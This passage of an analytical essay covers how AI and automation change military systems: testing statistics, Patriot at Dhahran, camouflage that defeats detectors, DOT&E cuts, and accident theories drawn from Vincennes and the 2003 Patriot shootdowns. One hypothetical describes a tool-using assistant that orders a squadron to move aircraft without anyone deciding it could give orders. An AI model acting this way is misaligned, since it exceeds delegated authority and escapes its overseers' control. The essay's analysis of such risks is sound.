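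With a launcher detector, for example, somebody must decide whether a vehicle that reloads launchers counts as one. Other people must label the pictures, get an ally's permission to use its satellite images, keep the data feeds running, adjust the alarm threshold when the fighting moves into a town, and then tell everyone who uses the results. Secrecy slows this work because the engineer who could find a fault may lack the clearance to see the data that caused it. Lindsay also expects enemies to tamper with the data, which gives counterintelligence staff more to do.

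He complains that the usual talk of a "man in the loop" overlooks the many loops, some inside others, in any real software system. In his view, armed forces that rely more on AI will depend more on people and find coordination harder.

Lindsay argues that algorithms increase the number of people needed, but he does not estimate by how many. Probasco's figures for Maven, 20 people in place of more than 2,000, seem to show a decrease, although they leave out some of the support work that Lindsay has in mind. That work would have to occupy nearly 2,000 people elsewhere to offset the reduction, which seems unlikely for a single corps.

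Software may also be able to do part of the new work. Lindsay thinks AI is best suited to stable, routine tasks, including administration and logistics. Language models have become much better at such tasks since he wrote, so they may take over some of the extra forms and reports. They help less when two agencies refuse to share a database or when officers disagree about what counts as a target. The Pentagon aims to use new commercial models within 30 days of their release, which is likely to add to this harder work, because after each change someone has to check whatever depended on the old model.

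### One screen instead of nine

Operators might find much of this puzzling, because their own work has become easier. Those who have had to copy coordinates between terminals would call Maven's single system simpler.

The F-35 can likewise be exasperating to programme but easy for ground crews to turn around. In September 2026 Colonel Charles Fallon of the US Air Force recalled the oil, hydraulic fluid and wrenches around older fighters. He said that little happens on an F-35 flight line between sorties, and that a jet needing only fuel and weapons can be ready in about 45 minutes. Major General Brian Laidlaw added that the aircraft had kept up high mission-capable rates during long and intense combat operations, according to Military Times' *F-35 proved combat readiness during Middle East deployments, Air Force officials say* (2026). Both officers were praising their own service's aircraft,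 and Laidlaw qualified his praise with "when properly resourced".

Algorithms can make a weapons system harder to understand when something fails, even if they make it easier to run the rest of the time. DOT&E warns that instability in the F-35's mission systems may force a pilot to reset them in flight, which could have severe consequences in combat. The maintenance software does not record these resets automatically, and pilots have tended to underreport them, so the official reliability figures overstate how stable the aircraft's software is.

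Combining several systems also changes how far a fault can spread. As Robert Williams and Yampolskiy summarise Perrow's theory, centralisation reduces complexity but tightens coupling. With nine separate systems, a wrong map might mislead only the users of one, and a colleague with a different map could spot the error. In a combined system, the wrong map misleads everyone at once, although a correction reaches them just as quickly, which is a considerable advantage if somebody finds the error in time.

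### Keeping the parts apart

Engineers typically reduce the number of connections between parts by grouping the parts into modules that exchange only a few agreed kinds of data. Without modules, a system of 20 parts has 190 pairs of parts whose connections must be checked. If the parts form four modules of five, each module has 10 pairs inside it and there are six pairs of modules, which makes 46 connections to check. Engineers can also repair one module without studying the other three.

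The replacement of Claude inside Maven suggests that AI can also be confined to a module. If the change went as smoothly as Palantir says, that is good evidence that the connections to the rest of the system kept working, but not that the new models give the same answers.

Dividing a system into modules helps as long as the modules stay separate. Parnas warned that problems grow with the number of connections engineers must define between subsystems, and get worse if those connections may change. Sculley and colleagues thought strict boundaries between modules were especially hard to enforce in machine learning, because developers cannot specify exactly what a model should do.

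Suppose a detector sends labels with confidence scores to software that ranks targets and ignores any label scored below 75%. Before an update, labels scored at 80% were correct 80% of the time. After the update, they are correct only 60% of the time. The message format and the ranking software have not changed, but the share of false targets among these labels has doubled from 20% to 40%. An engineer who inspects only the connection between the two modules will not find the problem.

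Sculley and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, keeping models isolated from one another and combining their outputs. This works best when the models make different mistakes. If developers train all the models on the same pictures, none of which shows a launcher under snow, the models may well all make the same mistake about a snow-covered launcher.

### Models that can use tools

Assaad and Williams say that an AI system's unpredictability will not exceed the bounds of the machine's purpose and capabilities. This is true of a vision model. It can label a water tanker as a launcher, but its output is always a box, a label and a confidence figure, and it cannot move a drone or order ammunition. Any harm depends on what people or other software do with the label. Robert Williams and Yampolskiy made a similar point in 2021, writing that the harm AI could do was limited to the power that people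 put directly in its control.

The claim fits a general-purpose language model less well, especially one with tools, which are programs the model can operate, such as a database search or an email account. The model's purpose might be to help the staff, which rules out very little. Assaad and Williams themselves describe foundation models, the large models behind such assistants, as designed for a wide range of tasks. The model's capabilities include every tool and every order in which it can use them. With ten tools there are 100,000 possible sequences of five steps, not counting differences in what the model might write at each step.

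Suppose an officer asks an assistant of this kind to get a runway cleared by noon. The assistant looks up which squadron has aircraft parked there and sends its crews a message telling them to move the planes. The squadron treats the message as an order. The assistant has permission for every step, and the officer gets the intended result, but nobody has decided to let the assistant give orders to a squadron.

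The limit set by capabilities still holds in such a case, but only trivially, and the limit set by purpose is too vague to be much use. Engineers can impose a firmer limit by restricting the tools. An assistant that can read the parking plan but cannot send messages would have had to leave the order to the officer. Separate software has to enforce the restriction, because the model may handle a written instruction as unpredictably as any other text. If the model can write and run its own programs, the limit depends on the security of the computers around it. This matters in practice for the AI agents that the Pentagon is developing.

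A model without any tools can still affect events through the officers who read its answers. Assaad and Williams are less concerned about a leader declaring war on a machine's recommendation than about the subtler influence of such systems on the people involved in the decision, which is harder to trace.

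## How far can testing show that such a system is safe?

Engineers who cannot trace every connection in a weapons system can still run it many times and count the failures. Such testing works well for finding common failures in conditions that testers can reproduce, but it cannot reliably rule out rare ones. It can also miss a failure entirely if the conditions that cause it occur only in war.

### Thirty thousand clean trials

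A target detector that gets 100 test cases right in a row could still have a true failure rate well above zero. A detector that fails 2% of the time would have a 13% chance of such a run (0.98¹⁰⁰). At a failure rate of 3%, the chance drops to just under 5%. Statisticians conventionally treat that chance as low enough to rule out higher failure rates, so they call 3% the 95% upper bound.

The same reasoning works for any number of trials. If the failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound on p is about 3/n, a result often called the rule of three.

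To show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. At ten trials a day, that takes more than eight years. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 trials.

How low the failure rate needs to be depends on how the system will be used. A missile-defence battery that fires a few dozen times in a war might be worth having even if it fails 5% of the time, and 60 trials without a failure would be enough to show that its failure rate is no higher than that. But its software also has to classify every friendly aircraft that flies past. If 10,000 fly past during a campaign, an error rate of one in 10,000 would mean about one misidentified aircraft.

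A computer can quickly test a detector on 30,000 recorded images, but those images may not be independent trials. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, tested detectors on 3,316 frames of military footage from 80 videos. Neighbouring frames show the same vehicle in the same light, so a detector that gets one right will probably get the next right. If a detector made no mistakes on any of the frames, counting each frame as a trial would put its failure rate below 0.1% under the rule. Counting each video as one trial gives a bound of nearly 4%. All the aerial footage came from 13 videos shot at one site in France, and 13 trials without a mistake cannot rule out a failure rate of 20%.

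### The enemy picks the cases

The rule also holds only if the trials are a fair sample of later use. Testers choose a range, a season and a set of targets, but the system may be used in another season, over a city, with smoke in the air and an enemy jamming the radios.

An enemy will also look for the cases the system handles badly. Suppose a detector misses 1% of trucks in a thorough test, and every truck it misses is parked under a bridge. Once the enemy notices that trucks under bridges survive, it parks its other trucks there too. The detector now misses nearly every truck, even though the test was accurate and the detector hasn't changed.

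Combat would be the best source of test cases, but it provides few that developers can use. An armed force may go decades without fighting a particular opponent. It also tends to keep its footage secret, and it may never identify a vehicle it destroyed in a strike. Liezenga and colleagues say that the scarcity of public military datasets limits the use of automatic target recognition.

After a software update, 30,000 trials without a failure are strictly evidence about the old version only. A force that installed a new model every 30 days and wanted the same assurance each time would have to run 1,000 trials every day. In practice, engineers carry over some of the old evidence when they know what a change affects. This is reasonable if they have only changed the colour of a map symbol, but much less so if they have retrained a neural network, because any of its responses may have changed.

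### One hundred hours at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the air base there did not fire at it. According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the system was looking for the missile in the wrong place because of a rounding error that grew the longer the computer ran.

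After Patriot's radar detects a possible Scud, the computer predicts where the object will appear next and processes only that part of the radar beam, known as the range gate. If the object appears inside the gate, the system confirms it as a Scud and continues to track it. If the gate is too far out of place, the system loses the missile.

To make this prediction, the computer needed the missile's speed and the time of the last detection. Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number, which the computer converted into seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals. The computer could hold only 24 binary digits, so it dropped the rest. GAO's figures imply that each tick came out about 0.000000095 seconds short. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, the error had reached a third of a second, long enough for a Scud to travel more than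 half a kilometre.

| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Approximate shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The error would have mattered much less in the job Patriot was designed for. Its engineers expected it to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2, and to operate for only a few hours in one place before moving to avoid detection. In Saudi Arabia it stayed in one place and faced missiles flying at about Mach 5. The shift grows with both the target's speed and the system's running time, so the shift for a Mach 5 missile after 100 hours is about 31 times that for a Mach 2 aircraft after eight hours.

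The Army had enough information to prevent the failure. On 11 February, the office responsible for Patriot received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. Its officials told GAO that the system cannot track a Scud once the shift reaches 50%. At 2.5% an hour, the shift reaches 50% after 20 hours, but the Army did not use the Israeli data to calculate this. Officials assumed that other crews were not running their systems for eight hours or more at a time.

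They corrected the software anyway and released the new version on 16 February. Five days later they warned crews that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not say how long. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours when the Scud arrived. The corrected software reached Dhahran the next day, delayed by the time needed to arrange air and ground transport in wartime.

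More trials of the ordinary kind might never have revealed this fault. If testers had restarted the computer before each of 1,000 simulated attacks, the range gate would have been almost exactly in place every time. With 1,000 successes, the rule of three would have put the failure rate below 0.3%. But the same system would have failed every time after running continuously for a day, so one trial at the 24th hour would have been more informative than the other 1,000. The Army ran an endurance test after the accident.

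Dhahran was still an easier case than many, because engineers could find the faulty calculation and correct it. GAO then checked the correction by repeating the key calculations. When a neural network misidentifies a vehicle, engineers have no single faulty line of code to repair.

### Vehicles under netting

The conditions that might make a learned model fail are also harder to list. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which developers trained or tested a model and those in which people use it. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) lists many such differences that make vehicle detectors less accurate from the air, including changes in road layout, lighting, image resolution and camera angle.

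In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle, none of them camouflaged, then tested it on seven of those types with and without camouflage. They scored it by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how accurately the detector names each vehicle and draws a box around it. The score fell from 86.6 without camouflage to 56.8 with it.

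The researchers then used an image-editing model to add camouflage to copies of the training pictures, and trained the detector on a mix of edited and original pictures.

| Test pictures | Score after training without camouflage | Score after training with artificial camouflage |
|---|---|---|
| No camouflage | 86.6 | 87.7 |
| All camouflage | 56.8 | 69.9 |
| Foliage | 54.1 | 74.2 |
| Netting | 60.4 | 74.8 |
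| Multi-spectral | 75.4 | 70.9 |

The new training recovered a little under half of the overall loss. It did not help with multi-spectral camouflage, which is meant to hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor. Stein and colleagues think the image-editing model had seen few examples of this material and so drew it unconvincingly. After they tuned the model with 14 pairs of pictures based on real examples, the detector's score rose to 76.5. Developers can therefore prepare a detector for a new appearance, but only if they know roughly what it will look like.

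The drop is large, but the test was small and unlike most drone work. It used one detector and 303 pictures from the web of camouflaged vehicles, mostly close-ups taken from the ground. The vehicles were generally easy to see, and the hard part was telling similar types apart. A detector viewing a vehicle from high above may fail to find it at all.

Liezenga and colleagues tested eight families of publicly available detectors, all trained on civilian pictures, on footage closer to that of a real operation. It showed people and vehicles filmed from drones and from the ground. The best overall score was 29.3 out of 100. Under a stricter scoring rule, no detector reached 10 on small objects filmed from the air. Extra training on drone footage of Chinese cities and suburbs raised scores for aerial views but lowered them for ground views.

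Some of the low scores are due to the scoring method. A box that left out a tank's gun barrel could count as a poor match, although a commander would mostly care that the software had found the tank. Liezenga and colleagues also had no detector trained on military footage for comparison, so the scores do not show how much of the difficulty came from the change of setting. The scores are still a good reason not to buy a detector on the basis of its civilian test results.

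Published tests often leave out difficult conditions. According to *AegisBench* (2026), a study of software that finds people from the air for search and rescue, researchers have tested such software almost entirely in clear conditions. The exception was a set of pictures with added fog, snow, ice and motion blur.

An enemy can design its camouflage to defeat the software. *VFACamou* (2026) reports that such camouflage significantly reduced the detection rates of several models while still blending into its surroundings. Decoys lead the software to report a target where there is none.

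Camouflage and decoys can fool both people and software, and software with an infrared camera may catch things that an analyst misses. But every copy of a model is likely to make the same mistake, so a trick that works once may work against the whole force until developers retrain the model. Testers can ask a separate team to play the enemy, but passing that test shows only that the system can resist the tricks the team tried.

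### Fewer testers

These problems create more work for testers, but the United States has cut the staff who oversee weapons testing. Congress established DOT&E in 1983 after scandals over inadequate testing, including one over malfunctions of the M16 rifle in Vietnam, according to a letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). The armed services run most of the tests, while DOT&E oversees the testing and reports to both the defence secretary and Congress.

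In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian staff to 30 and told officials to end its contractor support within seven days. His memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), says an internal review found redundant and non-essential work that the law did not require. He argued that this work slowed the delivery of weapons and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

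The office's civilian workforce was cut by between 63% and 76%, depending on the starting figure. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives 126 authorised civilian posts, while the posts listed in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89. A defence official told DefenseScoop that the office had 82 civilian staff. By January 2026 the office was back up to 45 authorised posts.

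The number of weapons programmes on DOT&E's oversight list also fell, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in fiscal year 2025. Some programmes had finished testing and the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others, so staff shortages do not explain the whole drop. The remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise. They also had trouble getting test data for about two months after their contractor support stopped. The reorganisation abolished a unit whose work included emerging technologies, although the office has rebuilt its cyber team almost to its old size.

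GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes, and Military Times notes that GAO did not identify a faulty weapon that reached troops as a result. That is only mildly reassuring, because an office with fewer staff is less likely to find such a fault.

The gap may be wider for new weapons. In February 2026, DOT&E oversaw only 15 of about 110 efforts in the "middle tier of acquisition", a procurement route that skips some of the usual steps. DOT&E staff worry that the armed services could use this route to avoid legally required tests. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's office for the responsible use of AI is also short of staff, with three of its ten posts filled in February.

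In a speech at SpaceX, Hegseth extended his argument about speed to testing, listing it among the areas where barriers now count as operational risks, according to the War Department. The Dhahran attack gives his argument some support, since the Army had released the corrected software nine days earlier. But the Army had learned of the fault from data recorders on Israeli-controlled Patriot systems. American commanders had chosen not to use such recorders because they feared that they might shut the system down. Former defence officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* likewise thought that Hegseth's cuts could speed up delivery but risked removing an independent check.

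The public can now see less of what testers find. On 30 July 2026, DOT&E's director, Amy Henninger, restricted access to 25 years of unclassified annual reports. The Pentagon said that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses, according to *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (The Straits Times, 2026). That danger is plausible, but the reports were also one of the public's main sources of information about problems like those with the F-35's software. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross have asked Hegseth to explain the decision, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). In their letter, they argue that the law requires an unclassified version, and they also urge him to reverse the staff cuts.

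### What a test can establish

Testing can support a claim about particular conditions much better than a general claim that a system is safe. For example, 3,000 independent trials without a miss could show that a detector misses fewer than one uncovered truck in 1,000 in daylight, over open desert, with one type of camera. Such a result is useful if crews can tell when they have left those conditions. Restarting after eight hours would have been a good limit for Patriot because crews could have followed it using a clock, but a ban on using a system against new camouflage is a poor limit because crews may not know that the enemy has any.

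Once engineers know how a system can fail, they can test for that failure and may need far fewer trials. A fault that always appears after 20 hours can be found in one long run. Developers of a learned model can keep the images that earlier versions misclassified and test every update on them. This will show whether an old fault has returned, though it may not reveal a new one.

Simulation lets testers try things that would be too dangerous or expensive on a range, such as thousands of missile attacks. GAO's investigators shot down simulated Scuds at Patriot's software test facility in Alabama. But a simulator that reset the clock before each attack would never have reproduced the failure at Dhahran. Stein and colleagues ran into a similar limit. Artificial foliage prepared their detector well for real foliage, but the first attempt at artificial multi-spectral camouflage did not prepare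 it well for real camouflage. Testers therefore need some real trials to find out where the simulation is wrong.

Testing can also show whether software does better than the people who would otherwise do the job, which is often more useful to know than whether it almost never fails. If analysts misidentify 10% of vehicles and the software misidentifies 5%, a test in which each identifies about 430 vehicles has an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. A commander could reasonably prefer the software on that evidence, at least in similar conditions, even though nobody has shown that its error rate is below one in 10,000.

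After a system enters service, monitoring can reveal conditions that the testers missed. One method is to compare new images with the training images and raise an alarm when they start to differ. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) examines the speed and accuracy of three tools for detecting such changes. An alarm indicates that the images have changed, but not whether the target detector has become less accurate. A good decoy might not set off the alarm, because it looks like the targets in the training images.

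Recording what happens each time the system is used gives stronger evidence than testing does. A detector that examines 1,000 vehicles a day will examine 30,000 in a month, far more than most test programmes could arrange. But somebody has to check the results against evidence from another source, or the detector's mistakes will be recorded as successes. A force that relies on these records also accepts that some failures will happen in combat before anyone knows about them, which is easier to justify when the software sorts images than when it fires missiles.

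## Are accidents with automated weapons inevitable?

If armed forces use automated weapons for long enough, some accidents are practically certain, but their frequency depends a good deal on design, training and how commanders use the weapons. In most of the cases that researchers have studied closely, someone had noticed an important fault before the accident. It is therefore hard to blame these accidents on bad luck alone, though better management might not have prevented all of them.

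### Three explanations

According to Perrow's normal accident theory, a tightly coupled system needs one central authority in charge because trouble spreads so quickly, while a complex system needs the people on the spot to be free to improvise because only they can see what is happening. A system that is both tightly coupled and complex needs both at once, and Perrow thought no organisation could fully provide them. The political scientist Scott Sagan later applied the theory to accidents in nuclear command and control.

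In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) assumes that an autonomous weapon usually works, then asks how much damage it could do between the moment it starts to fail and the moment a person corrects it. For example, a battery with 16 missiles might start firing at friendly aircraft, one missile every ten seconds. An officer who must authorise each shot, and who sees the mistake after the first, limits the damage to one missile. If a supervisor needs 30 seconds to understand the problem and stop the battery, it will already have fired three or four. If nobody can intervene, the battery fires all 16, and ten batteries with the same fault fire 160. Scharre calls this "mass fratricide", fratricide being the military word for killing one's own side. He thinks that better design, testing and training can reduce the risk but never remove it, so he wants a person in the loop as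 a fail-safe wherever possible.

High-reliability theory is more hopeful. It began with organisations that do dangerous, complicated work but rarely have accidents, such as the crews of American nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers. Researchers credit the organisations' habits: superiors defer to experienced operators, everyone studies small failures before they become large ones, and authority can move up or down as the situation requires. On this view, accidents should be concentrated in units that train badly or ignore their own near misses.

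Jeffrey Ding argues in *Machine Failing* (2024) that both theories overlook how a system is developed before the armed force receives it. He calls his account software development lifecycle theory. Contractors write most military software, usually by the waterfall method, in which they fix the requirements first, then design, build, test and deliver the software in that order. Users have little say until the tests near the end. Ding expects this to produce confusing screens, keep developers from learning how crews will really use the system, and leave known faults in place because fixing them so late costs too much. One of his examples is the Patriot failure at Dhahran, where developers had not expected crews to leave the computer running for so long.

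| Theory | Typical trigger | Decisions that matter most | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal accident | Parts interact in a way nobody expected | How complex and tightly coupled the system is | Simpler systems with more slack |
| High reliability | A badly prepared crew lets a mistake grow | Training and practice once the system is in service | Experienced crews who learn from near misses |
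| Software development lifecycle | A predictable fault that nobody fixed | Contracts and specifications, often a decade or more earlier | Early, repeated trials with users |

All three can be partly true of the same accident, but two tests help to separate them. If someone knew about the fault beforehand, the accident was not simply an unforeseeable interaction. Training was not the main problem if even an expert crew could not have coped.

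### A training tape in 1979

In 1979, American missile-warning computers falsely reported a major Soviet nuclear attack, and the United States began preparing to retaliate. In Ding's brief account, data from a training tape had entered the system just as a circuit in a ground station momentarily failed.

Nobody could reasonably have predicted that coincidence, so normal accident theory fits well. But a designer could have prevented the false alarm without predicting it, by keeping training data away from the computers that warned of real attacks, so Ding's theory may also partly apply. The system also had more slack than a missile-defence battery, and the alarm was recognised as false before anyone launched a missile.

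### Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser equipped with Aegis, was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's air force also used. Seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at the airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's crew believed the airliner was an F-14 fighter descending towards them, but it was climbing in its assigned air corridor.

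Researchers disagree about whether the crew or the Aegis combat system was more to blame for the downing of Iran Air Flight 655. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) write in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that Aegis worked correctly and identified a civilian aircraft gaining height, but that the crew did not take this in. Ding puts more of the blame on the way Aegis presented its data. Rear Admiral William Fogarty of the U.S. Navy led the official inquiry, and his report supports part of each view. The U.S. Department of Defense published it, with his superiors' comments, as *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

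Kahn and colleagues are right about the altitude. The ship's data tapes show that the consoles displayed the aircraft climbing steadily, but one sailor reported over the internal circuit that it was descending, and by the end he was shouting. The captain's chief adviser on air threats passed the report on without checking the console in front of him. A medical team suggested that the cause was "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress who expect an attack disregard data that don't fit.

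They overstate Aegis's ability to identify aircraft. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type, and that the sensors had given no clear sign that the airliner was not an F-14. The ship was receiving the airliner's ordinary transponder code, but Crowe pointed out that an attacker could send such a code to disguise itself.

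A chain of small events probably led the crew to label the airliner an F-14. To read an aircraft's transponder, the operator had to place a range gate over its position, and he placed it over Bandar Abbas as the airliner left. The gate did not follow the aircraft automatically, so it kept picking up signals from the airfield unless he moved it by hand. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far. The U.S. Department of Defense investigation could not identify the source of the signal the crew took for an F-14's. General George Crist, who headed U.S. Central Command, thought it might well have come from a military aircraft on the ground.

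The combination of weather, a parked aircraft and a gate in the wrong place is a good example of a normal accident. But operators would probably have complained in an early trial about a gate that stays behind when its target moves.

Ding's best evidence concerns the altitude display. In the mid-1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which developed Aegis, argued for an indicator to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. He had served in the Vietnam War on ships with forerunners of Aegis. His managers rejected the idea, so operators had to compare successive altitude readings in their heads, on paper or with a calculator. Jaffe recalls that the Navy discussed the software specification with RCA in a single meeting of a few hours. In 1988, Fogarty's team noted that the large screens used by the captain and his senior officers could not show current altitude at all. Crowe maintained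 that Aegis had performed as designed, but he also recommended looking into a way to mark aircraft on those screens as "ascending" or "descending", much as Jaffe had proposed more than ten years earlier.

Ding also discusses a later reconstruction by a naval officer, Kristen Ann Dotterway, that could explain how several people made the same mistake. Aegis may have given the airliner track number 4474 and then automatically replaced it with 4131, which another American ship had entered. When someone on the Vincennes asked about 4474, that number belonged to a US Navy aircraft coming in to land on a carrier, so the answer, "descending", would have described that aircraft and not the airliner. Fogarty's executive summary refers to the airliner as 4131 from its first detection and does not mention a change. If the reconstruction is right, this was another unexpected interaction, but Ding says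 a simple alert about the new number could have prevented the confusion.

Staffing also contributed. The captain had moved his best air-defence officer to a seat beside him and left an inexperienced officer in his old post. Crist thought this had removed a check on the information from the operators.

A better display might not have saved the airliner. Crowe thought the altitude report probably hadn't decided the matter, because the aircraft was flying straight at the ship, had not answered repeated warnings and was close enough to attack even while climbing. Crist thought the report "may have been pivotal". The captain had already held his fire once, when the aircraft was 20 miles away, which somewhat supports Crist's view. But waiting was also dangerous. An Iraqi jet had hit the USS Stark in the Gulf the year before, and the Navy had since made clear to commanders that they did not need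 to be shot at before responding. Ding's theory explains why the crew could so easily get the altitude wrong, but it only partly explains why the captain fired.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

In March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery's computer classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, a British inquiry found that the software's classification rules and the rules for firing were partly responsible. The friend-or-foe system, which should have identified the Tornado as British, had also failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through another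 battery.

Two more incidents followed within about ten days. A Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired a missile at the battery without injuring anyone. Then a Patriot shot down the F-18, killing its pilot.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's part in the war. In 30 days, Patriot crews engaged nine ballistic missiles. Eight of the intercepts succeeded and the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles harmed coalition forces. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights over the same period, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile.

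When friendly flights outnumber missiles by that much, a large share of the alarms from even very accurate software can be false. If the software mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile on one sortie in 10,000, it would produce about four false targets in 41,000 sorties. Added to the nine real missiles, that makes about 13 targets. Nearly a third of the alarms would be false, although the software was right about 99.99% of the flights. In a war with 900 missile attacks and the same number of flights, the same four mistakes would be less than half a per cent of the targets. It would be reckless for crews to fire at everything the software marked when there were only nine missiles, though sensible when there were 900.

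The Army had prepared for something like a larger war. According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot's procedures were largely automatic and its operators had learned to trust the software, as a heavy missile attack would require. Patriot's job in that campaign did not include shooting down aircraft, except to defend itself against anti-radiation missiles.

The actual record was better than one mistake in 10,000, with two aircraft lost in 41,000 sorties, or one in 20,500. Yet by Hawley's count, two of the 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft. By the rule of three, testers would have needed about 61,500 flights without a mistake to show beforehand that the rate was lower than one in 20,500. That is 50% more flights than the whole campaign provided.

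### A precaution that backfired

The F-18 shootdown is strong evidence for normal accident theory because a safety measure helped cause it. Commanders had put the launchers on standby in response to the loss of the Tornado, and without that precaution an officer would have had no reason to give the ambiguous order that led to the launch. There was no ballistic missile for the interceptor to hit, but its seeker found the F-18 flying nearby. Hawley describes the shot as automatic, but a CNA report quoted by Brookings says an operator approved the computer's recommendation "without independent scrutiny". It is therefore unclear how much of a decision anyone made.

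The Tornado shootdown fits Ding's theory better. Friend-or-foe identification had performed poorly in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had gotten it properly fixed. Operational tests had also shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft as anti-radiation missiles. The developers had not corrected this, and the Army had not taught its operators about it.

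That last omission is also a failure of training. Ding replies that better crews would have made little difference because they had so little time and information to decide whether to overrule the computer. This is persuasive for the crew that shot down the Tornado, but less so for the Army, which had chosen the default settings and the training and could have changed both without rewriting any software.

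Hawley, whom Ding relies on heavily, gives evidence for all three theories. He calls the shootdowns normal accidents, says that Patriot units were not high-reliability organisations, and blames the waterfall method. In an unpublished 1992 paper, he had warned the Army that it was heading for trouble with the automatic mode. The Army nevertheless reduced its crews' experience and training after the 1991 Gulf War. A senior member of the team that investigated the shootdowns read the paper and told Hawley that it had predicted everything that happened.

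Hawley argues that an accident can be both predictable and inevitable. Specialists like him, he says, are good at predicting which kinds of error a badly designed system will produce, but very poor at predicting when the errors will occur or how many there will be. A general who hears that some kind of accident will happen eventually can easily put off acting.

### Army and Navy habits

The US Navy's Aegis and the US Army's Patriot give their crews similar choices between manual and automatic operation, so Kahn and colleagues used them to compare the two services' habits.

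The Army relied more on automation, and the Navy more on people. The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and its training consisted largely of drills that rewarded speed. In the Navy, several trained sailors take part in identifying an aircraft, and they can do it by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned sailors that the friend-or-foe equipment might be faulty. The Army's crews accepted false targets from the computer, whereas the crew of the Vincennes largely created one themselves. Kahn and colleagues conclude that neither approach is safe by itself.

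The comparison can't show which approach is safer because it involves very few accidents, 15 years apart, and the Vincennes was in a gun battle at the time. The manual also dates from after the shootdown, so it may partly reflect lessons from it. Under the manual, sailors must assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and the correct friend-or-foe reply does not arrive. This rule weakens the contrast, because people following it could shoot down a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder, just as a computer could.

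According to Brookings, the Army's manual now allows crews to engage aircraft only in manual mode, while they typically engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode. This makes sense, since missiles leave less time to respond and friendly aircraft are far more common. But the rule would not by itself have saved either aircraft in 2003, because the computer had classified one as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. To prevent such accidents, somebody has to question the classification. Hawley reports that the Army now teaches crews to do this, though he still considers their training too short.

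Tighter control has drawbacks as well. After the F-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, so Hawley thinks the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. By luck, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

### Touch screens on the McCain

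Ding's clearest case is the collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which did not involve a weapon. On 21 August 2017, near the Strait of Malacca, the ship turned sharply to port and struck an oil tanker, killing ten sailors. About an hour earlier, the captain had switched the navigation system to a backup mode that let crew at different stations take over the steering. The crew became confused about which station controlled each propeller's thrust.

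The controls were touch screens, which give less physical feedback than levers. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the touch screens' design made the crew's errors more likely. Crews had regularly switched off the touch screen to avoid moving the rudder by accident, and they ignored fault warnings because the display was hard to read. The Navy employs specialists in designing equipment for human use, but the people modernising the system did not consult them. When the Navy surveyed its crews after the collision, they "overwhelmingly" preferred mechanical controls.

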